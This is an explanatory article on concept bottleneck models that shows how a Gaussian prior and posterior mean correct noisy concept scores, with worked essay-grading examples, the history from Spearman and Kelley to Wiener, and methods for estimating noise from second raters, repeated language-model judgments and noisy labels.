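# Correcting noisy concept scores with a Gaussian prior in interpretable models

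## Concept scores and the errors in them

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two stages. It first scores an input on a set of concepts, meaning properties a person can name and check, and then computes the prediction from those scores alone. Researchers have built such models to grade knee x-rays, identify birds and mark student essays. These models are appealing because a reader can see which properties a prediction depends on and dispute them one at a time. But the scores contain error, which affects both the prediction and its explanation.

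A long-established statistical method for correcting noisy numbers treats each one as a measurement of a hidden true value. It then replaces the measurement with the best estimate given both that measurement and what is known about how the true values vary. *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this method into a model that grades student writing. Whether the method helps depends on what kind of errors the concept scores contain.

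### How the model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this type of model its name and its standard form, f(g(x)). The function g turns an input x into concept scores, and the prediction head f turns those scores into the final prediction. The scores are the bottleneck because the input can affect the prediction only through them.

An essay grader might score two concepts, "organisation" and "use of evidence", from 0 to 1, and its head might compute a grade out of 100 as 40 times the organisation score plus 60 times the evidence score. An essay with scores of 0.80 and 0.40 then gets 32 + 24 = 56. A teacher who thinks the evidence deserves 0.60 can enter that score instead, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention, and the grade rises to 68.

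Training requires examples that carry concept labels as well as the right final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits the head to the concept labels and fits g separately.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits the head to the scores that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, trading error on the concepts against error on the final answer.

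Joint training lets the scores differ somewhat from the labels when that improves the final answer, which matters a good deal when the labels are wrong.

The bottleneck caused little or no loss of accuracy. On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, the joint model's typical error in the severity grade was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

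### Latent value, label and score

Three different numbers can describe the organisation of a single essay, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The latent concept value, z, is how well organised the essay really is, which nobody observes. Organisation, unlike the colour of a bird's wing, is not a plain fact, so "really" needs a definition. A workable one is the average mark that a very large pool of competent readers would give. The concept label, c, is the mark that an actual annotator wrote down. The concept score, s, is the number that the model outputs.

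Suppose that z = 0.65, c = 0.75 and s = 0.80. The error in the score splits into two parts:

s − z = (s − c) + (c − z), or 0.15 = 0.05 + 0.10.

Only the first part of the error can be observed. Concept accuracy, the usual measure of score quality, compares scores with labels, so it captures s − c but misses c − z. Koh and colleagues argue that interventions make sense only if the scores align with the true concepts, and they estimate that alignment from concept accuracy on held-out data. This estimate is only as accurate as the labels. If a model perfectly reproduced a lenient annotator's labels, it would have perfect concept accuracy, but its scores would all be too high.

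How a label error affects a model's scores depends on whether the error can be predicted from the text. If an annotator marks some essays carelessly, the model can't tell which ones from the text, and with enough training essays it will tend toward the average label for essays of that kind. But if annotators habitually give longer essays higher labels, the model will learn that habit along with the concept.

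### Where the errors come from

Concept labels can be wrong because annotators disagree and get tired. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 audit by Luccioni and Rolnick, who found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Penaloza and colleagues expect a higher error rate in the labels for concept bottleneck models, which may need a hundred labels per image instead of ImageNet's one.

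Cleaning the labels can replace one kind of error with another. The bird attributes in CUB were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. This corrects occasional labeling mistakes, but it also applies the label "black wings" to a crow whose wings are out of the frame.

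Concept definitions also overlap. Zhao and colleagues list overlapping rubric dimensions as a source of error, along with annotator disagreement and ambiguous answers. Their own rubric for short answers includes clarity in the definitions of both "Clarity / Precision" and "Fluency / Readability". In the essay grader, a good quotation in the wrong paragraph could lower the score for organisation or for use of evidence, and two careful readers may divide the penalty differently.

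Concept scores can be wrong because the input is hard to read. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained models on photographs with and without sensor noise, blur, missing pixels or similar damage. At the harshest of five levels, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images, and accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. Such damage is extreme, but it shows that scores can be badly wrong with no annotator involved, and that the size of the error can vary widely between inputs. It may not be clear from the score that the input was unreadable. In an example from Penaloza and colleagues, a conventionally trained model gave a probability of 1.00 that a bird had white underparts. When a block covered the bird, the probability fell to 0.01. That score indicates near certainty that the underparts were not white, although the image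 no longer showed them.

The model itself also introduces error, even with perfect labels and clear inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies too little training data as one cause. It also notes that a head that sums weighted scores can amplify errors in the heavily weighted concepts. In the essay grader, an error of 0.1 changes the grade by four points if it is in the organisation score and by six if it is in the evidence score.

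Many concept labels now come from language models. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) uses them to annotate concepts and warns that the annotations can be wrong or inconsistent. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT filled in the CUB attributes for each species, its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. Coin tosses would match yes-or-no labels about half the time, so the figure presumably measures something narrower, such as overlap among the attributes marked present. The version of ChatGPT dates from about 2023, and current models may well do better.

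A model trained on these labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels. This is probably because the wrong answers were the same for every bird of a species, and a consistently wrong description can still distinguish one species from another. Reasonable accuracy on the final task is therefore weak evidence that the concept labels are right.

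Some models use no concept labels, so they have no c to check the score s against. Two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested compute each score by comparing the image with the concept's name, using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

### What wrong labels cost

Park and colleagues ran the most systematic test of label noise. They took CUB and AwA2 (37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes) and flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability. Then they trained a concept bottleneck model on the result. The table gives their figures for CUB under independent training. The last row shows the accuracy after a simulated expert replaced every concept score with the correct value.

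| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 96.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Species identified correctly | 74.3% | 57.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% | 4.0% |
| The same, with all concepts corrected | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy fell by 11 points, from 96.5% to 85.4%, while the final prediction collapsed. With 112 attributes, that drop means about sixteen wrong answers per photograph instead of about four, which helps explain the collapse. The model's internal representations also matched the true concepts less closely, with an alignment score that dropped from 84.3 to 58.4. AwA2 held up better at 20% noise, where accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.3%, but at 40% noise it fell to 41.9%. Flipping the species labels instead of the concept labels did little harm.

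The damage was very uneven. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, which was true of about 23% of them. Some concepts will always meet that definition, but the gap between the two groups was striking. At 40% noise, the susceptible concepts were right 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6%. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the experiment was repeated with different random flips. These concepts also mattered most to the predictions. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight were all susceptible.

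Park and colleagues suggest that label errors affect rare attributes most, and a simple calculation supports this. If 5% of birds have some attribute and 40% of labels flip, 41% of photographs will be labelled as showing the attribute, but only about one in fourteen of those labels will be correct.

Real annotators do not make errors purely at random, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for a real data set. But Park and colleagues also tried more structured noise, including errors confined to groups of related concepts such as wing colours, and found broadly similar losses.

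Penaloza and colleagues report that mislabelled concepts cut performance "by 25% in some cases". In their own jointly trained models, though, label errors damaged the concept scores more than accuracy. In one experiment they altered labels within groups of related concepts, so that red wings might become brown. They measured concept scores by AUC, the chance that the model scores an image with the concept higher than one without it; 0.5 is guessing. With 40% of groups altered, accuracy on AwA2 fell only from 90.0% to 87.8%, while concept AUC fell from 0.959 to 0.735. On CUB, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and concept AUC from 0.937 to 0.652. In a milder test, they flipped labels more often where the original CUB annotators had marked them as uncertain, and accuracy dropped by only two points.

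The training method seems to determine whether noise mainly harms a model's predictions or its concepts. When Park and colleagues trained a model jointly on CUB with 40% noise, it still identified 50.1% of the birds, compared with 4.0% under independent training, but its concept accuracy was 57.3% instead of 85.4%. This is arguably the worse outcome for a model whose main appeal is that people can read its concepts, because the prediction accuracy hides the damage to them.

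Penaloza and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the training objective, while Park and colleagues changed the training algorithm and then had the simulated expert fix the most uncertain scores. The Gaussian correction leaves the trained scorer alone and adjusts the scores it produces. The bottom row of the table suggests a limit to how much this can help. At 40% noise, even perfect concept values bring accuracy only to 53.1%, because the head also learned from bad labels. The head would therefore need refitting as well.

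### The statistical terms

The correction uses a few standard statistical ideas. Suppose five essays have true organisation values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their **mean**, or average, is 0.6. Their **variance** measures how spread out the values are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.02. The **standard deviation** is the square root of the variance, about 0.14, and is on the same scale as the values.

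**Covariance** measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For two concepts, it is the average, across essays, of the product of each essay's differences from the two means. If the same five essays have evidence values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the covariance between organisation and evidence is 0.014. It is positive because the better organised essays also tend to use evidence better. A covariance of zero would mean there was no linear relationship between the two.

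A **Gaussian distribution** is the bell curve, and its mean and variance determine it completely. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A Gaussian over several concepts needs a mean and a variance for each concept and a covariance for each pair.

A **prior** is a distribution that describes what one believes about an unknown value before seeing the evidence. For the essay grader, the prior describes how organisation varies across essays. A **posterior** is the updated distribution after seeing the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each candidate value is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed score if that value were true. If the prior is centred on 0.60 and the noisy score is 0.80, the posterior is centred between them.

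Feng and colleagues also use a prior and a posterior, but theirs concern which concepts a model should use, not how to correct the scores of concepts already chosen.

**Squared error** is the square of the distance between an estimate and the true value, so an error of 0.2 counts four times as much as an error of 0.1. The correction aims to make squared error small on average over many essays, but it can make individual scores less accurate. For example, if an essay deserves 0.90 and happens to receive exactly 0.90, pulling its score toward 0.60 introduces an error.

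## The Gaussian measurement model and its posterior mean

The correction assumes that the latent concept values have a Gaussian prior and that each score adds a random Gaussian error to the latent value. In symbols:

z ~ N(μ, Σ), s = z + ε, ε ~ N(0, D), with ε independent of z.

The symbol "~" means "has the distribution", and N(μ, Σ) is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. If the model scores K concepts, z, s and the error ε are lists of K numbers. The K-by-K matrix Σ has each concept's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of concepts elsewhere. The matrix D has the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

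The model assumes that the errors average zero, so the scorer is not lenient or harsh overall. The zeros in D mean that errors in the organisation score are independent of errors in the evidence score. Because ε is independent of z, errors are as large on average for excellent essays as for weak ones. The model builder also has to know μ, Σ and D, and in practice estimates them from data. Zhao and colleagues use the same model, with μ fixed at zero.

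### Correcting one score

Suppose that, for organisation alone, true values have mean 0.6 and variance 0.04, the noise variance is 0.02, and an essay scores 0.9. The essay's true value may be 0.9, or it may be 0.8 with an error of +0.1. Under the prior, true values near 0.8 are almost twice as common as those near 0.9. An error of +0.1 is about 0.8 times as likely as no error. Multiplying these two ratios, as Bayes' rule requires, makes a true value of 0.8 about one and a half times as probable as 0.9.

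Algebra finds the best value exactly. Write τ² for the prior variance and σ² for the noise variance. The posterior density of z is proportional to

exp(−(z − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(s − z)² / 2σ²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in z, so the posterior is another Gaussian. Its mean is at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

(z − μ) / τ² = (s − z) / σ².

Solving for z gives the corrected score:

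μ + ρ(s − μ), where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The factor ρ is the reliability, the share of the score's variance that comes from the latent value. In the example it is 0.04 / 0.06 = 2/3. The corrected score keeps two-thirds of the essay's distance from the mean, so 0.9 becomes 0.6 + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.8.

The posterior variance, τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²) = ρσ², is also the expected squared error of the corrected score. The raw score's expected squared error is the noise variance σ², so the correction multiplies it by ρ, reducing it here from 0.020 to 0.0133. Scores that are already reliable therefore gain little. At a reliability of 0.95, the correction removes only 5% of the expected squared error.

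### Why no other rule does better

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any rule that uses only the scores. This is true for every distribution with a finite variance, Gaussian or not.

Let m(s) be the average true value among essays with score s, and let g(s) be any other way of turning a score into an estimate. Split the error of g into two parts:

z − g(s) = (z − m(s)) + (m(s) − g(s)).

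Squaring both sides and averaging over essays gives

E[(z − g)²] = E[(z − m)²] + E[(m − g)²] + 2E[(z − m)(m − g)],

where E stands for the average. The last term is zero. Among essays with the same score, m − g is a fixed number, while z − m averages zero by the definition of m. The middle term can't be negative, and it is zero only if g agrees with m. So any departure from the posterior mean adds error.

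For example, suppose three essays all score 0.9 and their true values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Estimating 0.8 for each gives a mean squared error of 0.0067, compared with 0.0167 for leaving them at 0.9. The difference is 0.01, the square of the distance between the two estimates.

With several concepts, the same argument applies to each one, except that m is now the average true value among essays with the same full set of scores. No neural network that received only the scores could beat this estimate, but a rule that also used the essay's text might well do so.

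### Correcting several scores together

Good organisation and good use of evidence tend to occur together, so each score carries some information about the other concept. The joint correction uses it by replacing the single factor ρ with a correction matrix A:

corrected scores = μ + A(s − μ).

To find A, consider the error that remains after correction, e = (z − μ) − A(s − μ). If e were correlated with the scores, they would still contain usable information about it. So choose A to make that correlation zero. The noise is independent of z, so the covariance between z and s is Σ, and the covariance of s with itself is Σ + D. The condition is therefore

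Σ − A(Σ + D) = 0, which gives **A = Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹**.

The superscript −1 marks a matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number. With one concept, the formula reduces to τ² / (τ² + σ²).

This is where the Gaussian assumption matters. When z and s are jointly Gaussian, quantities with zero correlation are fully independent. The remaining error e then averages zero whatever the scores are, which makes μ + A(s − μ) the posterior mean. In other words, for Gaussian variables the best rule of any kind is a linear one. The covariance of e is the posterior covariance:

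Σ − Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹Σ.

It does not depend on s. Under this model, an essay with strange scores gets the same stated uncertainty as a typical one.

Bayes' rule leads to the same answer by another route. As with one concept, set the derivative of the exponent to zero, now using the precision matrix Ω = Σ⁻¹:

Ω(z − μ) = D⁻¹(s − z).

Writing s − z as (s − μ) − (z − μ) and collecting terms gives

**A = (Ω + D⁻¹)⁻¹D⁻¹**, with posterior covariance (Ω + D⁻¹)⁻¹.

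The two expressions for A are equal because (Ω + D⁻¹)Σ = I + D⁻¹Σ = D⁻¹(Σ + D), where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the first and last terms on the left by (Ω + D⁻¹)⁻¹ and on the right by (Σ + D)⁻¹ gives the two expressions for A.

The covariance version is convenient for someone who has estimated Σ from data. The precision version shows that the posterior precision is the prior precision plus the measurement precision. In the one-concept example, the prior contributes 1/0.04 = 25 and the score contributes 1/0.02 = 50. The total is 75, so the posterior variance is 1/75, or about 0.0133. Zhao and colleagues use the precision version because their model learns Ω directly.

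### An example with two concepts

Suppose organisation and evidence both have mean 0.6 and prior variance 0.04, and their true values have a correlation of 0.8. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Organisation is easy to score, with a noise variance of 0.01. Evidence is harder, with a noise variance of 0.04. The matrices are:

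- Σ has rows (0.040, 0.032) and (0.032, 0.040).
- Σ + D has rows (0.050, 0.032) and (0.032, 0.080).
- A = Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹ has rows (0.731, 0.108) and (0.430, 0.328).

Each row of A gives the weights for one corrected score. The row for evidence puts more weight on the organisation score (0.430) than on the evidence score itself (0.328), because the evidence score is so noisy.

Now take an essay that scores 0.9 for organisation and 0.4 for evidence. These are 0.3 above the mean and 0.2 below it:

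- organisation: 0.6 + (0.731 × 0.3) − (0.108 × 0.2) = 0.80
- evidence: 0.6 + (0.430 × 0.3) − (0.328 × 0.2) = 0.66

The evidence score moves from well below its mean to slightly above it. Correcting each concept separately could not do this, because it would only move the score part of the way to its mean.

| | Organisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Corrected alone | 0.84 | 0.50 |
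| Corrected jointly | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Expected squared error, raw | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Expected squared error, corrected alone | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Expected squared error, corrected jointly | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Almost all the benefit of joint correction goes to evidence, the noisier concept. Organisation gains very little because the evidence score is less reliable than its own.

The result for evidence seems less odd if we apply the one-concept formula in two steps. First, we predict evidence from the organisation score alone. The slope of that prediction is the covariance divided by the variance of the organisation score, 0.032 / 0.050 = 0.64. An organisation score 0.3 above the mean therefore predicts evidence of 0.6 + (0.64 × 0.3) = 0.792, with a remaining variance of about 0.0195. Second, we use this prediction as the prior and update it with the evidence score. The score's weight is 0.0195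 / (0.0195 + 0.04) = 0.328, so the estimate moves about a third of the way from 0.792 to 0.4, which gives 0.66. The evidence score lowers the estimate, but the estimate stays above the mean of 0.6 because it starts from 0.792.

The outcome depends heavily on the correlation of 0.8. If the correlation were zero, the corrected score for evidence would be 0.50, and at about 0.6 it would almost equal the mean. Overestimating how closely the concepts move together can therefore turn below-average scores into above-average ones without good reason.

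The corrected value is also uncertain. The posterior standard deviation for evidence is about 0.11, so there is a 29% chance that this essay's true evidence score is below average.

The correction also makes the evidence score much less accurate for an essay that is well organised but poor in evidence. If the true values are 0.9 for organisation and 0.4 for evidence, the correction raises the expected squared error for evidence from 0.040 to about 0.076. Such essays are very rare under the assumed prior, because a true gap of 0.5 between the concepts is almost four standard deviations. They may be more common in real classes.

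### What remains true without Gaussian distributions

The formula for A uses only means, variances and covariances. Even if nothing is Gaussian, it gives the smallest expected squared error of any linear rule, provided those quantities are right.

The one-concept case shows why. Consider every rule of the form μ + b(s − μ), where b is some number. The error of such a rule is (1 − b)(z − μ) − bε. Since z and ε are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

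(1 − b)²τ² + b²σ².

The first term is the error from shrinking true differences toward the mean, and the second is the error from the remaining noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = τ² / (τ² + σ²), which is ρ again. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. Adding a constant to the rule doesn't help, because it would only introduce an average error. Similarly, with several concepts, the best linear rule is the one whose remaining error is uncorrelated with the scores.

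This expression also shows that b can differ from its best value and still reduce the error. With a prior variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.02, the best value is 2/3, but any b between 1/3 and 1 gives a smaller error than the uncorrected score. For instance, b = 0.5 gives an error of 0.015, compared with 0.0133 at the best value.

The linear rule is not always the best of all possible rules. Suppose that organisation took only two true values, 0.4 and 0.8, equally often. The mean and variance would still be 0.6 and 0.04, so the linear rule would still correct a score of 1.0 to 0.87, a value that no essay has. The posterior mean would be 0.80, because a score of 1.0 makes it nearly certain that the essay belongs to the better group.

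### Spearman, Kelley and Wiener

Psychologists and engineers derived versions of this correction long before concept bottleneck models existed. Charles Spearman, a psychologist studying intelligence, supplied its central quantity in a 1904 article. Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates the start of test score theory to that article.

Spearman wanted to correct correlations rather than individual scores. He realised that random error makes two traits look less related than they are, and showed how to undo this with repeated measurements. If two measurements of one trait have independent errors, their covariance is τ² and each has variance τ² + σ². The correlation between them, called the reliability, is therefore τ² / (τ² + σ²), which is the same ρ that appears in the score correction. Dividing the observed correlation between two traits by the square root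 of the product of their reliabilities recovers the true correlation.

In the essay example, the reliabilities are 0.8 for organisation and 0.5 for evidence. The true values have a correlation of 0.8, but the scores would correlate at only 0.51. Spearman's formula gives 0.51 / √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Spearman and the statistician Karl Pearson quarreled over the formula. Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both mental and physical traits. Spearman argued that measurement error had lowered the figure for mental ability, and estimated the true correlation at 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it could produce correlations above 1, and that Spearman had given no proof.

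Spearman published a proof of his correction in 1907. Traub recounts that proofs by Spearman and by William Brown first stressed in 1910 that the errors must be independent. Brown also doubted that real errors were random. Spearman answered that his correction applied only to "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones, and that investigators who found linked errors should design a better experiment. The Gaussian model imposes the same restriction through the zeros in D and the independence of ε and z.

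The step from correlations to individual scores is usually credited to Truman Kelley, an American statistician of education. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, cites Kelley's 1947 textbook for the formula

estimated true score = (1 − reliability) × mean + reliability × observed score.

This is μ + ρ(s − μ) with the terms rearranged. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) gives it as one way to estimate an examinee's true proportion of correct answers. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* derives the factor ρ by linear regression. The covariance between true and observed scores equals the true-score variance, so the slope of the line predicting true scores from observed scores is the true-score variance divided by the observed-score variance. This derivation doesn't need a Gaussian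 assumption either.

Kelley was cautious about the reliability coefficient, which the formula depends on. In *The Reliability Coefficient* (Kelley, 1942), he called it "a quantitative statement of an act of judgment", because someone has to decide that two measures are similar enough to compare. According to Traub, his 1923 textbook had already warned against giving people the same test twice, since memory would make the errors correlated.

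Brennan accepts that Kelley's estimates have a smaller error variance but argues that this comes "at a substantial price". One drawback is bias. For essays with a true value of z, the corrected scores average μ + ρ(z − μ), so strong essays tend to come out too low and weak ones too high. This bias appears when one groups people by their true scores. Brennan describes it, not quite correctly, as a bias for people with low or high observed scores. Among people with the same observed score, the estimate is correct on average, by the definition of the posterior mean.

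In the one-concept example, the correction increases the expected squared error for essays whose true value is more than about 0.32 from the mean, which is roughly one essay in nine. It reduces the error for essays near the mean by enough to lower the average error, but a teacher looking for exceptional students would have reason to object.

Corrected scores are also less spread out than the true values, so they are unsuitable for measuring how varied a class is. In the same example, the true values have a variance of 0.040, the raw scores 0.060 and the corrected scores 0.027. Brennan points out that the usual reliability ratio, true variance divided by score variance, makes no sense for corrected scores. Here it would be 1.5, but reliability cannot exceed 1.

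Another drawback is that the corrected score depends on the choice of mean. Correcting one concept leaves the ranking unchanged if everyone's score moves toward the same mean, but can change it if each group's scores move toward that group's own mean. Brennan notes that a person then has as many estimates as there are groups to which they belong. Suppose one school averages 0.5 and another 0.7, with a reliability of 2/3 in both. An essay scoring 0.62 at the first school becomes 0.58, while one scoring 0.58 at the second becomes 0.62. Using the school means may reduce the average error, but few students would accept the result as fair.

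Joint correction can change rankings even with a single set of means. In the two-concept example, the essay scoring 0.9 for organisation and 0.4 for evidence has a corrected evidence score of 0.66. An essay scoring 0.6 for both stays at 0.60, so the essay with the lower original evidence score ranks higher on evidence after correction.

Engineers reached the same ratio by a different path. Norbert Wiener worked out how to recover an electrical signal from a noisy recording, in a study that had limited circulation during the Second World War and appeared as a book in 1949. Andrey Kolmogorov had independently solved the related problem of predicting and interpolating such series in 1941. In its simplest form, with noise unrelated to the signal and the whole recording available, the Wiener filter splits the recording into frequencies and multiplies each one by

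signal power / (signal power + noise power).

Power at a given frequency is a variance, so this factor is ρ for that frequency. The filter leaves frequencies where the signal is strong almost unchanged and suppresses those that are mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues note that their correction reduces to this scalar factor, and to Spearman's reliability, when the concepts are unrelated.

The comparison also helps explain what joint correction does to related concepts. Suppose, for simplicity, that organisation and evidence both have a noise variance of 0.02, with the same prior as before. Instead of frequencies, split each pair of scores into its average and its gap, organisation minus evidence. These two quantities are uncorrelated, so the one-concept formula applies to each separately:

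- The average has a true variance of 0.036 and a noise variance of 0.010, so its reliability is 0.78.
- The gap has a true variance of 0.016 and a noise variance of 0.040, so its reliability is 0.29.

The correction therefore keeps most of the information about an essay's overall quality but removes most of the difference between the scores for its strengths and weaknesses.

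## Estimating the prior and the noise

The correction matrix depends on the prior covariance Σ and the noise variances in D, and a model builder starts out knowing neither. A large file of concept scores does not contain enough information to find both. It reveals only the covariance of the scores, which is the sum

V = Σ + D.

Under the Gaussian model, the scores follow N(μ, V). Different splits of V into Σ and D therefore predict the same distribution of scores, so the split is not identifiable, however many essays we collect.

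For example, a score variance of 0.06 might consist of 0.04 of real variation and 0.02 of noise, for a reliability of 2/3. It might also consist of 0.01 of real variation and 0.05 of noise, for a reliability of 1/6. With a mean of 0.6, the correction moves a score of 0.9 to 0.80 in the first case and to 0.65 in the second.

Several concepts together reveal somewhat more. D has zeros off its diagonal, so the covariance between two scores equals the covariance between their latent values. Only the K noise variances are missing. Substituting Σ = V − D into A = ΣV⁻¹ makes this plain:

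**A = I − DV⁻¹**.

V can be estimated from the scores, but D has to come from another source, and the choice of D strongly affects the corrected scores. In the two-concept example, noise variances of 0.01 for organisation and 0.04 for evidence changed the essay's scores from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.80 and 0.66. Noise variances of 0.03 and 0.02 fit the same V equally well, but they change the same scores to 0.59 and 0.53.

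### A second measurement

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they measure blood pressure and diet. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that correcting for measurement error requires information beyond the main data. Ideally, researchers observe the true value for some participants. If they can't, they can measure some participants twice.

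If two raters mark the same essays and make independent errors of the same average size, the covariance between their marks is τ², as in Spearman's correction. For example, if each rater's marks have a variance of 0.06 and the covariance is 0.04, the noise variance is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02.

Regression gives the correction more directly. When the second mark is regressed on the first, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the first, 0.04 / 0.06 = 2/3, which is the reliability. With several concepts, regressing each second mark on all the first marks gives the rows of A. Keogh and White point out that this requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

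Comparing two raters measures the noise in their marks, not in a model's scores. Running a trained network again doesn't provide a second measurement, since it normally gives the same essay the same score. But the second measurement can come from a different instrument with different precision, because its noise doesn't affect its covariance with the model's scores. A teacher can mark a sample of essays, and the slope from regressing the teacher's marks on the model's scores estimates the reliability of those scores.

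A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the slope. If the teacher is as noisy as the model and marks 100 essays, the standard error is about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.67 is compatible with a true slope from about 0.52 to 0.81. *Does Timing Matter?*, a paper on measurement error in biology, warns that researchers rarely have such extra data and that estimates from small samples are highly skewed.

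The two measurements must also have independent errors. Keogh and White describe evidence that the errors in food diaries aren't independent, because the same person tends to misreport in the same way each time. Their more realistic model allows for a constant shift, an error that grows with the true value, and a correlation between repeated errors. Repeated diaries aren't enough to estimate any of these. If half of the noise variance in the essay example were common to both raters, their covariance would be 0.05. The noise variance would then appear to be 0.01 instead of 0.02, and the reliability 0.83 instead of 0.67.

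### Resampling a language model

When a language model scores the concepts, a second score is easy to get by running the model again, because its answers vary from run to run. This variation is only part of the error. Each score is z + b + e, where z is the true score, b is the error the model repeats every time it scores that essay, and e is the error that changes between runs. The difference between two runs is e₁ − e₂, because b cancels. Using the covariance between runs to estimate the variance of z therefore counts any variation in b as real variation in the essays. If the model is lenient by 0.1 on every essay, b is constant and doesn't affect the variances or covariances.

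Resampling often misses the larger part of the noise. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, one judge model scored the same answers ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being judged. Across three different judge models, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. The variance between judges was therefore about 5 to 17 times the variance within one judge.

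In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade their own and each other's answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average score of 8.02 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99. Using several judges averages out such differences, but Zhu and colleagues note that any bias shared by the whole panel remains in the average.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two language models score their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, and measured how often a wrong solution scored at least as high as a right one. Repeating the scoring more times made the rankings more stable, but some pairs stayed in the wrong order. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that this persistent bias would account for 91–99% of the remaining ranking error.

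A noise variance estimated by resampling is therefore best treated as a lower limit. To estimate the remaining noise, the second measurement should come from a source that tends to make different errors, preferably a person.

### Learning the correction from labels

If some essays have labels close enough to the latent values to stand in for them, the model builder can learn the correction directly by using least squares to regress these trusted labels on the scores. This avoids having to estimate Σ or D. For organisation, a trusted label might be the average of twenty readers' ratings. If each reader's noise variance is 0.04 and the readers' errors are independent, the average has a noise variance of 0.002.

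*mecor* (2021), a software package for correcting measurement error, lists four kinds of study that can supply the error model: internal validation, replicates, calibration and external validation. An external study uses a different population. Reliability depends on how much the essays vary, so it doesn't carry over from one school to another, but the noise variance is more likely to. For example, if the noise variance is 0.02 in both schools, the reliability is 2/3 in a school where the true values have a variance of 0.04 and 1/3 in a school where they have a variance of 0.01.

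More surprisingly, ordinary noisy labels can teach the right correction too. Let c = z + η, where η is the label error, and let g(s) be any rule for correcting scores. Its average squared distance from the labels is

E[(c − g)²] = E[(z − g)²] + E[η²] + 2E[η(z − g)].

If η averages zero and is independent of both the scores and the latent values, the last term is zero. The middle term doesn't depend on g. The rule g that comes closest to the noisy labels therefore also comes closest to the latent values, and that rule is the posterior mean. If g has to be linear, least squares finds the best linear correction.

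Image researchers use this result to train networks without clean pictures. *Noise2Noise*, a 2018 paper on image restoration, made the approach well known. It also shows that noisy targets add variance equal to the variance of their noise divided by the number of training examples. *Learning Clean Generative Processes from Noisy Measurements* (Kruse, Baldassari and Dokmanić, 2026) shows that a network's excess loss on the noisy targets is exactly its average squared distance from the posterior mean. Noisy labels therefore increase the amount of data needed but don't distort the answer. In the essay example, with a label noise variance of 0.04, a straight-line correction needs about four times as many labels as it would with perfect labels.

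The result depends on the independence of η, and a trained scorer can easily violate it. A scorer that has picked up the annotators' habits, such as favouring longer essays, makes some of the same errors as the labels. Let κ be the covariance between the score's error and the label's. The slope of the labels on the scores becomes

(τ² + κ) / (τ² + σ²).

In the example, κ = 0.01 raises the slope from 0.67 to 0.83. If the scorer reproduces the annotators' errors exactly, κ equals σ² and the slope is 1. Least squares then leaves every score unchanged, even though the scores are as noisy as before.

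Even careless errors can cause this problem if the scorer has memorised its training labels. Zhao and colleagues fit the scorer and then the correction on the same training set, so the problem could arise there. Fitting the correction on new essays would avoid the memorised errors, but not those that come from the annotators' habits. Avoiding those requires labels from people who don't share the habits.

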